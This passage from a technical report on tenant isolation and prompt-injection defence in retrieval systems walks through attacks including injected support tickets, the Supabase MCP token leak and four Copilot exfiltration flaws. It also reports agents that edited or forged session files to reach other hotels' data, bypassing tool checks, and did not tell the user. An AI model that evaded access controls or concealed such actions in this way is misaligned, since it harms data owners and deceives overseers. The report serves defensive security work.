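| Two layers, up to 3 roles per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× | Over twice as fast, with about 3× memory |
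| Two layers, up to 9 roles per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× | Uses the single index unless given more memory |

The tree pattern produced the best result because most of its documents belong to few roles, so a split creates few copies. For the top 100 results, its advantage rose to 13.5 times the speed with 1.24 times the memory. When permissions were random, nearly every split duplicated many documents. The running example's 11.8% is closest to the third row, but the example's departments share only the company-wide chunks, so its structure is closer to the tree.

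In the last row, partitions bring little benefit. One partition per role was about as fast as the row-level rule but used seven times the memory. Users in this case can read more than a quarter of the data, so a search of the single index soon finds enough readable results. With partitions, a user with nine roles may have to search several of them.

These tests paired random queries with random users, so a document's relevance was unrelated to whether the user had permission to read it. Ordinary users ask mostly about documents they are allowed to read, which would speed up the row-level rule and probably reduce HoneyBee's lead. The prediction model also assumes that relevance and permission are unrelated, though Zhong and colleagues found that moderate errors in its settings hardly changed the result.

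Another test used partitions that contained only pointers to one shared table of embeddings. With one partition per role, this reduced memory use from more than six times that of a single index to about three times. However, searches took roughly three times as long because the computer had to fetch the links and the embeddings from different parts of memory.

### Access-aware indexing

HoneyBee has to copy a role's documents as a group, even if only some of them need a better location. The access-aware method of Han and colleagues starts from smaller pieces. It first sorts the records into blocks by the exact set of roles that may read them, so that no record appears twice. It then changes this layout in two ways, within a storage budget:

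- Copying adds a block to another block whose readers are a subset of its own. If sales and finance may both read block A and only sales may read block B, adding a copy of A to B lets sales search one block instead of two. Everything in the enlarged block is still readable by sales.
- Merging combines two blocks without using extra storage. The result may contain records that some of its users may not read, so searches for those users need a filter.

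Blocks of a few thousand records or more get an HNSW index, and the database scans the smaller ones. A search begins with the blocks that contain only readable records. If a short search of a mixed block then finds nothing that could beat the distance of the k-th best result so far, the database stops searching that block. In the tests, it could stop early on at least 68% of its visits to mixed blocks.

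VEDA recalculates the benefit of possible changes after each step, while a faster version, EffVEDA, uses a simpler procedure. On a million image records, VEDA took 77 to 1,339 seconds to plan the layout, depending on the budget, and EffVEDA took 2 to 4 seconds.

Han and colleagues compared both methods with HoneyBee and with SIEVE, which builds indexes for the filters that were most useful in past queries. Each method could use storage up to 1.1 times the size of the data. The table gives average speeds over a range of search settings.

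| Data | Roles | Storage with one index per role | VEDA / EffVEDA compared with SIEVE | VEDA / EffVEDA compared with HoneyBee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 images | 82 | 11.4× | 2.2 / 2.2 times as fast | 13.2 / 12.6 times as fast |
| 2,029,997 text records | 87 | 5.3× | 5.6 / 4.2 times as fast | 42.6 / 32.6 times as fast |
| 212,404 book reviews | 64 | 15.1× | 2.6 / 2.6 times as fast | 8.7 / 8.5 times as fast |

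The large lead over HoneyBee depends partly on the small storage budget. With 10% extra storage and roles that overlap heavily, HoneyBee can separate few roles, because it has to store all of a role's documents together to separate it. Han and colleagues also generated the permissions for these tests, giving a few departments much more data than the rest. The ratios should differ for a company with different patterns, although smaller pieces plausibly have an advantage wherever roles overlap.

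The advantage shrinks for users with several roles, who can read more of the data. Han and colleagues therefore add one index of the whole store and use it, with a filter, when a user is allowed to read more than 80% of the store. With this addition, VEDA's speed was close to SIEVE's at high recall. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, a single filtered index was competitive when users could read an average of 28.5% of the store. These figures are hard to compare because 80% is a threshold that Han and colleagues set, while 28.5% is an average for one set of permissions. A company whose users can typically read a quarter of the store or more should test the speed of a plain filtered index before building anything else.

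Neither system is a security boundary in the way a separate database is. HoneyBee's partitions and VEDA's merged blocks can contain chunks that the user isn't allowed to read, and only the filter keeps those out of the results. If the filter failed, a hijacked session could read everything in the partitions that the system searches for that user. That may be less than the whole store, but the software chooses partitions for speed and doesn't guarantee any limit. A company that wants blocks with nothing forbidden in them could use EffVEDA's copying stage without the merging, but there would be more blocks to search.

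### Choosing an arrangement

The minimum separation a store needs depends on how much harm a leak would cause. Whether that separation is practical depends on how much the permissions overlap. Some arrangements also become too expensive for a company to run as the number of tenants grows.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| A few tenants with separate data, where one leak could end the business | A separate database and login for each tenant |
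| Dozens of tenants with separate data | A separate collection for each, with logins that can read only one |
| Thousands of tenants with separate data | A namespace for each |
| One company whose departments share little | A namespace for each department and one for shared documents |
| One company with many overlapping roles | A single collection with row-level rules; HoneyBee or VEDA if searches are too slow |
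| Users who can read most of the store | A single filtered index, with the few sensitive documents elsewhere |

Companies can combine these methods. A software company with thousands of customers might give each one a namespace and then filter by role inside it, so that a mistake in a role filter exposes only that customer's documents. It can also keep the documents of a bank with unusually strict requirements in a separate database without moving any other customer's.

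The company in the running example fits the fourth row. Its eleven namespaces need no copies, and two searches per question cover everything the sales employee may read. If the company still considers its salary lists too sensitive to depend on the application naming the right namespace, it could move them to a separate database that the general assistant has no login for, and give the payroll staff their own assistant.

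## Enforcing the split when the model follows an attacker

The eleven namespaces limit the sales employee's hijacked session to 5,900 chunks only if the attacker cannot change which namespaces the database searches. An injected instruction can change anything the model writes, so ordinary code must take the namespace and any permission filter from the identity the user proved at login and add them to the query where the model's output cannot change them.

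### One injected request in two designs

A model searches by calling a tool, a function that the application offers it. The model writes the arguments, and the application runs the call. The two functions below differ in who chooses the namespace:

```python
def search_named(query, namespace):
    return db.query(namespace, embed(query), k=5)

def search_own(query):
    user = verify(session.login_token)
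    hits = []
    for ns in ["company-wide", user.department]:
        hits += db.query(ns, embed(query), k=5)
    return best(hits, 5)
```

The web server controls the session, which holds the token that the login system issued to the employee. The model can neither read nor change the session.

Suppose the planted support ticket contains an instruction to look up salary bands in the personnel namespace. With `search_named`, the model supplies both arguments, "salary bands" and "personnel". The database receives a valid service credential and the name of a real namespace, so it returns the five nearest personnel chunks, and the application pastes them into the prompt.

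With `search_own`, the model can supply only the query text, here "salary bands". If it adds a namespace, the call fails because the function has no such argument. The server reads the employee's department from her token and searches the company-wide and sales namespaces, so the attacker gets five chunks that she is already allowed to read. Adding "personnel" to the query would change its embedding, and perhaps the ranking, but not which namespaces the server searches.

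A developer could also keep the namespace argument and have the server check it against the user's rights. The sales employee's session would then get an error when it asked for personnel. The check does less for people who may read several departments. Suppose a manager with access to both sales and personnel opens the assistant to ask about a sales contract. The table shows how many chunks an injected instruction could reach in each session:

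| Who chooses the namespace | Sales employee | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with no check | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| The model, with a check against the user's rights | 5,900 | 10,800 |
| The server, which adds every namespace the user may read | 5,900 | 10,800 |
| The server, which adds only the department in use | 5,900 | 5,900 |

To get the manager's lower figure, the company must let her choose a department outside the chat, for example in a menu, and store her choice on the server. The two middle rows have the same totals, but a check on the argument works only if every tool includes it. Baig and colleagues point out that with n tools and m tables of tenant data, the number of places where a developer can forget a filter grows with n × m.

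### Letting the model choose among permitted tenants

Baig and colleagues compared designs of this kind in 373 trials with AI agents that answered questions about hotel bookings. The user was allowed to see data from three hotels and was working in one. One version of the booking tool took a hotel number, which the server checked against the user's rights. A second took no hotel number, and the server instead read the hotel from a session file. A third kept the number and the check but added a standing instruction to the agent never to fetch another hotel's data. A trial counted as a leak if the agent obtained data from a hotel other than the one in use.

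In the most revealing test, the user asked for another hotel's figures, supposedly to prepare a comparison:

| Version of the tool | Trials | Visible attempts | Leaks through the tool | Leaks around the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked hotel number | 41 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| No hotel number | 56 | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Checked number and standing instruction | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check approved all 26 attempts because the user had rights to all three hotels. Approval may have been correct if the user wanted a comparison, but the server would receive the same call if a planted document had prompted it.

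The absence of leaks with the standing instruction is weaker evidence than it looks. Baig and colleagues tested the instruction only on Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models, and the GPT-5.6 models refused the request even without it. With Claude, the instruction reduced leaks from 18 in 18 trials to none in 18. They did not test it on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini, which were much more open to injection. With the checked number, both models obeyed a message styled as a privileged system order in all 18 of their trials, and Gemini also obeyed an instruction hidden in a guest's note in 9 of 18.

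The same injected messages caused no leaks in 108 trials of the other two versions, but these trials cannot show that removing the hotel number stopped an injection. All 108 used Claude or GPT-5.6 models, which had also refused the messages when the tool took a hotel number. The 24 visible attempts in the table are better evidence because those agents did try to reach another hotel, and the tool accepted none of their calls.

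### Keeping the identity out of the agent's reach

In the 12 leaks that bypassed the tool, the agents changed the session file, which stored the user's hotel as plain text and which they could edit from a command line. Seven overwrote the file and five wrote a new one. None mentioned this in the answer to the user. Baig and colleagues' first monitor checked only for a switch to a different file, so it caught just the five that wrote a new one.

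Eleven of the twelve were Gemini agents and one was GPT-5.4 mini. Claude never changed the file, even in 15 comparison trials where it had a command line. A company that changes models cannot rely on the new one to leave the file unchanged, but it can decide whether its agent gets a command line.

A signed token prevents this kind of forgery. The login system lists the user's tenants in the token and signs the list with a private key. The server verifies the signature before every search and rejects the token if an agent has edited the list. Baig and colleagues sent their production server seven kinds of request with missing, altered or unsigned credentials, and the server refused them all. Signing does not help if an agent can read someone else's token, because the server will accept that token as valid.

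The code that reads the token also needs care. An early version of Baig and colleagues' system accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, so two group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same tenant.

A server can also check one identifier but use another to fetch data. Anthropic's *AI data-sharing opt-in bypassed by mismatched org and project*, made public in August 2026, describes such a flaw in the web interface of Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases. Each request to Supabase's AI assistant named an organisation and a project. The server looked up the organisation's rules on sharing data with AI, then read the project's data without checking that the organisation owned the project. A user who belonged to two organisations could therefore name the one with permissive rules alongside a restricted project owned by the other,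 and the server would send that project's data to OpenAI.

The flaw let users override an organisation's decision not to share its data, though it gave them no data they couldn't already read. Claude Mythos Preview found it by analysing the code, and according to Anthropic's report, no one had yet reproduced the attack on a running system. Supabase released a patch on 9 August. This mistake is harder to make in `search_own` because a single verified token determines both whose rights apply and which namespaces the server searches.

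### Gated retrieval with three tenants

In *Securing the Agent* (2026), Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat measured what happens with and without such checks in OGX, an open-source framework for AI applications formerly called Llama Stack. Their gating starts before the search, when the server compares the user's attributes, such as team and role, with those the store requires. During or after the search, the server removes any chunk the user is not allowed to read.

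The experiment used three tenants, for finance, engineering and legal, with 100 synthetic documents each and some overlap in topics. The system ran in four configurations, with and without gating, and with either the client (the program on the user's side) or the server running the tool calls. Each configuration received 300 permitted questions, 300 cross-tenant probes and 90 injection probes. A typical cross-tenant probe was a finance user asking for engineering documents. The injection probes tried to override instructions, impersonate a role, invoke a debugging mode or manipulate the context.

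| Who runs the tool calls | Gating | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked | Median time for permitted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 98–100% | 72 of 90 (80.0%) | 3.6 s |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 | 3.4 s |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 56 of 90 (62.2%) | 7.5 s |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 | 6.4 s |

Gating added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the authentication server took about 14 milliseconds, finding the tenant's store took 5, and evaluating the rules took less than 1. The gated configurations were still faster overall because the outside model's response time varied by much more than 19 milliseconds.

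Without gating, the injection probes leaked less often than plain questions. The leaks came from ordinary ranking, as Arceo and Narsing also note, and did not require hostile wording. With gating, hostile wording could not change the tenant, because the model did not choose it. The experiment therefore supports the design, but it did not test an attack on the user's identity, because a simple mock service matched each token to the correct tenant.

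Under Arceo and Narsing's assumptions, there had to be zero leaks unless the code contained a bug. They assume that the login system matches each token to the right tenant, that every document gets the correct owner label at ingestion and keeps it, and that the database applies filters correctly. They also assume that the model may leak anything it receives, so the checks have to come before the prompt. How much confidence zero leaks in a few hundred probes can justify is a separate statistical question.

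Gating worked equally well when the client ran the tool calls, but only because the test client always used the gated search. Someone who controls the client can make it call an ungated search, and the leaks return. The Supabase flaw included a similar mistake. The rule that disabled AI sharing for sensitive health projects ran only in the user's browser, so anyone could skip it by sending a request directly to the server.

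Arceo and Narsing recommend running the whole exchange on the server, which added about three seconds per question in their tests. For retrieval alone, a faster option should work, in which the client runs the tool calls, as long as the server offers no ungated search and takes the tenant from a verified token each time.

### Lost results when the filter comes after the search

Arceo and Narsing also measured how many permitted results a filter after the search can lose. OGX's test database, sqlite-vec, couldn't filter during a search, so OGX fetched five times as many chunks as it needed and removed the forbidden ones afterwards. The table shows recall for the five best permitted chunks:

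| Chunks in the store | Recall |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

No forbidden chunk got through at any size. But at 50,000 chunks, the size of the store in the running example, users would find almost nothing. Recall fell in exact proportion to the size of the store, which suggests the test was unusually harsh. With 25 candidates and three equal tenants, about eight candidates would normally belong to the user, enough to fill the top five. Recall could fall this far only if other tenants' chunks outranked nearly all of the user's own.

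Real questions would probably lose fewer results. But a company that sees such losses may be tempted to loosen the filter, so the choice of database indirectly affects security. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter during the search, such as PostgreSQL with the pgvector extension, Qdrant or Milvus. They report a recall of 1.000 for these at every size. That may be optimistic for approximate indexes, because a filtered graph search can also miss readable chunks.

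### A simulation of missing filters

Developers sometimes forget a filter or write it incorrectly. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) simulated such faults in a store of 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. When application code applied the tenant filter after retrieval, 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked, but none did when a single PostgreSQL query did both the search and the filtering.

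The difference probably reflects the set-up more than the databases. Both versions ran on PostgreSQL, and Budigi and Sirigiri do not explain how they introduced the faults or how often. If a fault means that the filter is missing, the leak rate is approximately

$$P(\text{leak}) = P(\text{filter missing}) \times P(\text{another tenant's chunk in the top } k)$$

With 20 equal tenants, five results and no link between relevance and tenant, the second probability is

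$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^5 \approx 0.9999997$$

The leak rate would then equal the fault rate. Two leaks in 1,000 queries would mean that the filter was missing from two queries, a number either chosen for the simulation or determined by its settings.

The zero for PostgreSQL is just as uninformative. Budigi and Sirigiri attribute it to filtering by the database engine and conclude that no one can forget the filter. But in their published query, the tenant filter is an ordinary condition in the query text. If a developer left it out, PostgreSQL would return every tenant's documents unless the table also had a row-level rule. A fair comparison would remove the tenant condition from both versions and keep a row-level rule on the table in only one of them.

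A real bug is also more likely to affect one function every time than to affect searches at random. An attacker gets nothing unless they find that function, but can use it for every search once they do. If each search instead had an independent 0.2% chance of lacking a filter, a hijacked session with 200 searches would have about a 33% chance of at least one leak.

Baig and colleagues tested failures of this kind more directly. On a local copy of their database, the application's login could read only filtered views of the data, so a query to an underlying table produced an error. In a similar set-up with row-level rules, a query returned nothing if the application had not set the user's identity.

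The production system used a weaker design because changing the production database required approval. A single module of the application adds the tenant filter to every query and rejects hand-written ones. This protects against a forgotten filter, but the database login can read every tenant's data, so any code that connects without the module can too. The weaker design was also slower for users with many tenants. With 20 tenants, a query took about 10.1 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds through the views, mainly because the database lacked a suitable index.

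### Logins that ignore the rules

In 2025, General Analysis demonstrated an attack through a login that is exempt from row-level rules (described in Willison, 2025). The attack used Supabase's connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to tools and data. In the demonstration, a developer asks the AI agent in the code editor Cursor to list recent support tickets. The attacker's ticket contains an instruction to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent does so, and the attacker reads the tokens there.

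The database had row-level rules, but the agent logged in as `service_role`, which bypasses them. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says the connector does not bypass row-level rules, but acknowledges that it was running with higher privileges in this case. The two accounts agree that the rules worked as designed but did not apply to that login.

General Analysis constructed the "Supabase data leak" scenario, though *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) lists it among real-world incidents. Supabase wrote in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through the connector. The case is good evidence that the attack works, but not that it has happened to anyone.

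Supabase had tried to make the model more resistant by having its connector wrap query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them. It tested the warnings on weaker models that were easier to deceive, and also experimented with classifiers for dangerous content. Supabase found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. A read-only mode stops the agent from writing stolen data into a ticket, but the data may still leak through other channels.

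Supabase now advises developers never to connect an agent to production data, but a company that wants its assistant to answer from current contracts cannot follow that advice. The company can instead give the assistant a database login that is subject to the row-level rules, and pass the user's verified identity with each query.

Limiting the AI to the employee's own access rights doesn't stop an outsider from exploiting them. Willison (2025) reports another demonstration, in which Cato Networks' researchers attacked a connector for Atlassian's workplace software. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing hidden instructions, and an employee asked the AI to process it. The AI followed the instructions with the employee's privileges and copied internal data into the ticket.

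### Outdated permissions and wrong labels

A filter that works correctly can still enforce outdated permissions. Retrieval systems usually copy permissions from the system that holds the original documents, because checking every chunk against that system would be slow. If a job updates the copies each night, someone who loses access in the morning can still retrieve the documents until that night's update.

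A login token also holds a copy of the user's permissions. Suppose the sales employee transferred from personnel this morning, after she had logged in. Until her token expires, the server still searches the personnel namespace for her, and an injected instruction can reach 4,900 chunks that she should no longer see. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this period but require more frequent contact with the login system.

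Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's metadata and updating its embedding in a separate table. There was no gap when both updates were in a single transaction. But the 3.54 milliseconds is only the time one program needed for two consecutive writes on a test database. They did not measure the delay when permissions pass through a queue or a nightly job, where a transaction would help most and is hardest to arrange.

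Baig and colleagues found outdated information in their own system. Their application kept a hand-written list of tables that noted which ones mark deleted rows instead of removing them. Three notes were wrong, and one of them caused the application to return deleted rows as if they were current. The team now compares the list with the live database in every test run. A company could test copied permissions the same way, by comparing a sample of chunks with the source system each day.

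Wrong labels are harder to detect. If someone saves a salary list in the sales folder, the ingestion job labels its chunks "sales", and every later check approves them for the sales employee. To find such documents, the company has to examine their content, for example by searching each namespace for terms that belong in another.

A missing label should make a chunk unreadable. In one large table that Baig and colleagues examined, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant, and both of their designs hid those rows from everyone. Hiding them was safe, but it could make totals and summaries seriously incomplete without warning the user.

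Labels can also fail to cover related records. In the hotel system, a booking at one company can point to a guest record that another company created. This happened in 15.72% of rows for one type of link, and every such record that Baig and colleagues inspected contained a name and telephone number. A query that filtered the bookings but not the linked guest records would have exposed other companies' guest records.

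The same mistake is possible in RAG systems that search small chunks and then fetch the surrounding pages for context. The search may apply the permission filter, while the second lookup uses only a document number. The second lookup needs its own filter, because if a document contains sections with different permissions, an injected instruction could retrieve pages that the first filter would have removed.

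### Caches, connections and conversations

A shared cache of answers can bypass both the permission filter and the key service. Suppose someone in the personnel department asks about salary bands, and the application saves the answer under the wording of the question. If the attacker then sends the same question through the hijacked sales session, the application returns the saved answer without searching the store. Some caches also match similar questions, so the attacker would not need the exact wording. To prevent this, the application can include the user's permissions in the cache key.

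Database connections can carry over an identity in much the same way. Opening a connection takes time, so applications often keep a pool of open ones and reuse them for different users. If the application sets the user's tenant on a connection and doesn't reset it, the next user searches with the previous user's rights. Baig and colleagues warn that every query would then look correct and the audit log would show nothing unusual.

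They avoided the problem by opening a new connection for each request. They had expected the delay to be negligible, but it averaged 638 milliseconds, more than 20 times as long as a typical query. Part of the delay came from the encrypted remote connection they used for the measurements. They now think a connection pool with a reliable reset is worth reconsidering, though a failed reset would again expose one user's data to another.

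The experiment also produced a real case of agents sharing session data. All the session files were in one directory, and some agents used a file from a neighbouring trial. The server recorded those actions under the trial that owned the file, so one Claude agent appeared to have obeyed an injected instruction that another agent had followed. In a company, the same confusion could lead investigators to suspect the employee whose token an attacker used.

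Conversation histories are also a problem because they contain chunks from earlier searches. If an employee changes departments and continues an old conversation, the model can still read the personnel documents it retrieved before the transfer. It can also still read them if she shares the conversation with a colleague who has fewer rights. Arceo and Narsing therefore keep histories separate for each tenant and check permissions again at every turn. Their security experiments measured only retrieval, so they don't show how well these two measures work.

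An attacker's instructions can also persist. Gaire and colleagues describe malicious text that survives in files shared between sessions or agents. In a RAG system with shared memory, an instruction from one user's hijacked session could therefore take effect in another user's session, with the second user's rights.

### The Asana exposure

Tenant separation failed in a commercial product in 2025 without any attacker. On 1 May, the project-management software company Asana released an MCP connector that let customers query their data through AI applications. On 4 June, it discovered a bug that could have let users of the connector see other organisations' data. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's notice to customers, which attributes the problem to Asana's own code and not to a hack. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) reports that Asana took the connector offline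 from 5 to 17 June and reset all connections.

The Asana bug was present for about five weeks, but UpGuard reports no indication that anyone viewed another organisation's data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* therefore overstates what is known when it describes "a month of leaks".

The cause is also unclear. Lyons, a reporter for The Register, notes that Asana's incident report gives no details of the coding error. The error could have been a missing filter, a shared cache or a mistake in matching users to organisations, and each would need a different fix.

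Asana offered customers logs of their users' activity and asked them to review what they had accessed through the connector and delete anything that was not theirs. Deleting all of it may have been difficult because the connected AI applications could have kept copies in their chat histories.

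## Limiting what leaks from data the user may read

Even with correct partitions, the sales employee's session can read 5,900 chunks, and an injected instruction can use her rights to search all of them. Between June 2025 and August 2026, security researchers disclosed four flaws of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot assistants. In each case, the assistant retrieved only data that the victim had permission to read, so stricter separation between users would not have helped.

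### Four flaws in Copilot

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes a flaw that Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could email instructions to an employee, and Copilot could later follow them without her clicking anything. The security firm Field Effect lists chat histories, documents and content from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, as at risk. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* notes that Copilot restricts each employee to her own data, which can still include sensitive material.

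The data-security company Varonis reported the other three flaws, each of which required the victim to click a link to Microsoft's site. *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The link made Copilot run an attacker's instruction in the victim's logged-in session, which continued even after the victim closed the chat. The attacker could ask for the victim's location, recent files and earlier conversations. The attack worked partly because Copilot's safeguard against sending out personal data covered only the first web request.

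*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. The attacker could access whatever the victim could, including security codes sent by email, meeting notes and any salary or acquisition documents in the index. According to Taler, the leak required three faults. The service treated text in a link as an instruction, cleaned the model's output only after the browser had started to display it, and trusted a domain that would fetch other web addresses on request.

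Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another attack on Copilot Personal. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar or OneDrive, the injected instruction could make Copilot search those too. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email that contained a password. The Gmail connection worked as designed, since the user had authorised Copilot to read the mailbox.

| Flaw | Product | Data within reach | Permissions used | Known abuse | Repair by Microsoft |
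|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Chat histories, documents, SharePoint content | The employee's | None | Server changes in May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Personal details, files, conversations | Those of the user's open session | None | Update in January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Email, calendar, SharePoint, OneDrive and other indexed content | The employee's | None | Server changes, announced on 4 June 2026 |
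| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Connected email, files and calendars; chats and stored memory | The user's, including access to connected accounts | None | Fix on 18 August 2026 |

In EchoLeak's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none". Malwarebytes' *"Reprompt" attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports no evidence of real attacks using Reprompt. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists SearchLeak as not exploited, and Microsoft gives CoSnitch the same status. Microsoft can inspect its own servers, but it doesn't say in either record what it looked for. Victims would have struggled to notice a CoSnitch attack because, according to Varonis, the outgoing request looked like Copilot fetching any other web page.

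Customers could not fix these flaws themselves, and Microsoft took months to fix them. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, according to Willison (2025), about four months before the fix. The Next Web dates the report of Reprompt to August 2025, five months before the update. For CoSnitch, the gap was about eight months. Until a fix arrives, how much a session can read depends on limits the customer has already set.

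Severity scores are a poor guide to how much data an attack can leak. On the standard ten-point scale, Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 and CoSnitch 8.8, although SearchLeak could expose a company's internal files. Microsoft rated the threat to confidentiality as high for both. CoSnitch scored higher because Microsoft also rated the threats of tampering and service disruption as high, while SearchLeak had no rating for either.

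### Narrower searches and a cap on chunks

An employee's permissions cover everything she might need in her job, but she usually needs much less for a single task. Suppose the sales department has 70 customers and keeps 70 chunks about each. When the employee opens the assistant from a customer's page, the server can limit the search to that customer's 70 chunks. As with namespaces, the server has to base this limit on the page she opened, not on anything the model writes.

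The server can also count the distinct chunks it has returned and stop at a maximum, M. This adds a third ceiling to the earlier two, the size of the reachable set and the number of results that the searches can return:

$$L \le \min(|S_{\text{task}}|,\; k \times N,\; M)$$

Here S<sub>task</sub> is the part of the reachable set that the server allows for the current task. The table shows the effect on a hijacked session with 200 searches and 5 chunks per search:

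| Restriction | Chunks the session can search | Most it can return |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 5,900 | 1,000 |
| One customer and the company-wide chunks | 1,070 | 1,000 |
| One customer only | 70 | 70 |
| Permissions and a cap of 40 | 5,900 | 40 |
| One customer only and a cap of 40 | 70 | 40 |

The second row improves on the first, although the total doesn't show it, because no more than 70 of those 1,000 chunks could come from the sales department. The rest, at least 930, would be company-wide.

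Narrowing each session to one customer also limits what a customer can gain by planting an instruction in a ticket. The customer's tickets appear only in sessions about its own account, so the instruction can expose only documents about that account. Those may include pricing notes the company would rather keep private, but not other customers' contracts.

A cap works best against an attacker who copies whatever comes up. Suppose 20 of the 5,900 chunks are especially sensitive. An attacker who obtains 1,000 chunks at random would get about 3.4 of the 20 on average. A cap of 40 would reduce that to 0.14. But an attacker who knows what to search for might find all 20 in four searches, well within the cap. Only narrowing the search or moving those chunks elsewhere would prevent that.

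The period a limit covers matters as much as the number of chunks it allows. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Isolated but Exposed* that common agent frameworks stop after 5 to 20 tool calls per user request. If every call were a search returning 5 chunks, a user could read 25 to 100 chunks per request, and the count would restart with the next one. A limit per conversation has the same weakness, because a direct attacker can open a new conversation. If the server allowed each user 40 new chunks a day, reading all 5,900 would take at least 148 days.

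An indirect attacker who hijacks 25 sessions capped at 40 chunks each would still get 1,000 chunks, as many as from the single uncapped session. A company-wide alert for an unusual number of users reaching their caps on the same day might reveal the attack.

Some legitimate work needs many chunks. An employee who wants to compare the contracts of all 70 customers needs at least one chunk from each, so a cap of 40 would stop her. The application could let her raise the cap for one task with a button outside the chat that the model cannot press. The company can measure how many chunks ordinary sessions use and set the normal cap so that few of them exceed it.

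### Redacting text before the model reads it

A chunk may be relevant to a question but contain details that the answer doesn't need. If software removes those details before the chunk enters the prompt, the answering model cannot reveal them, whatever instruction it follows. *SD-RAG* does this with rules in ordinary language, such as an instruction to hide patients' names. It works as follows:

1. At ingestion, the system compares the embedding of each rule with those of the chunks, and attaches the rule to the chunks most similar to it.
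2. When a question retrieves some chunks, the system gathers their rules, ranks them and keeps the most relevant.
3. A redaction model applies these rules to the retrieved text. Its prompt does not include the user's question, so an instruction in the question cannot affect the redaction.
4. The answering model receives the redacted text and the question.

The system can redact text in two ways. With extraction, the model lists the sensitive phrases and the software replaces them with placeholders. With rephrasing, the model rewrites the text to comply with the rules. The experiment compared both with a baseline that put the rules, the original text and the question into one prompt.

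The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer obeys. The completeness score measures how well the answer covers the facts in a reference answer that contains nothing sensitive. Both range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Privacy, no injection | Privacy, injection | Completeness, no injection | Completeness, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.502 | 0.199 | 0.689 | 0.583 |
| Rephrasing | 0.729 | 0.585 | 0.622 | 0.584 |
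| Extraction | 0.827 | 0.779 | 0.598 | 0.582 |

The injection lowered the baseline's privacy score by 0.303 but extraction's by only 0.048, which supports redacting in a separate step. But even with extraction, answers broke about 22% of the relevant rules under attack and 17% without one. This version is not reliable enough to protect salary lists, because the redaction model missed some details and the answering model could then repeat them.

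Without an attack, extraction also scored about 0.09 lower than the baseline on completeness, because the redaction model removed some harmless content.

The privacy scores may be somewhat too high, particularly for rephrasing. The test counted a rule as broken only if the answer contained a telltale word, such as "Dr. Smith" for a rule about doctors' names. An answer that identified the doctor without naming him would pass.

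The experiment was also small. It tested two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B, on 20 synthetic articles with one hand-written injection that asked for the full context. Stronger models might redact more accurately. But each article had its own index, which made the right rules easier to find. In a store of 50,000 chunks with hundreds of rules, the system could fail to retrieve a rule and leave the details that rule covers in the text.

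A further test combined all 20 articles and added summaries made from groups of chunks. With rephrasing, searching only the summaries raised the privacy score from 0.739 to 0.813 but lowered completeness from 0.637 to 0.535.

*SD-RAG* assumes a trustworthy document store, which is its most serious limit against indirect injection. Its redaction model reads the retrieved chunks, so an attacker could plant a ticket containing an instruction to redact nothing. The system also joins the chunks into one text before redacting them, so one hostile chunk could affect how the others are redacted. Redacting each chunk in a separate call should confine the damage to the hostile chunk, but it would take more calls and miss details that become sensitive only when two chunks appear together.

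Ordinary code is safer than a language model for redacting details with a fixed format, such as account numbers or a salary column in a spreadsheet, because it doesn't follow instructions in the text. The company can run it when documents are ingested if no user of the assistant needs those details. *SD-RAG* redacts after retrieval instead, because privacy rules change and some depend on the surrounding text. It needs at least two model calls per question instead of one. Extraction took longer than rephrasing, though the paper says the extra time was not dramatic even on an older graphics card.

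Redaction can also fail when the attacker already knows part of the answer. The paper gives the example of a police database that hides the names of people who committed minor offences. An attacker asks what offence John Doe committed and learns that "a man" did not pay for parking. The search used the unredacted text, so if there is only one John Doe in the database, the attacker can guess that he is the man.

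### Closing the ways out

In an indirect attack, the retrieved text still has to leave the session. Lists of approved web domains are a common defence, but attackers can also send data out through an approved domain. *EchoLeak* (2025) reports an attack that bypassed several of Copilot's defences and sent data out through a Microsoft domain that Copilot trusted. SearchLeak also depended on a trusted Microsoft service. Taler therefore advises companies to check whether any approved domain will fetch a URL that someone else supplies.

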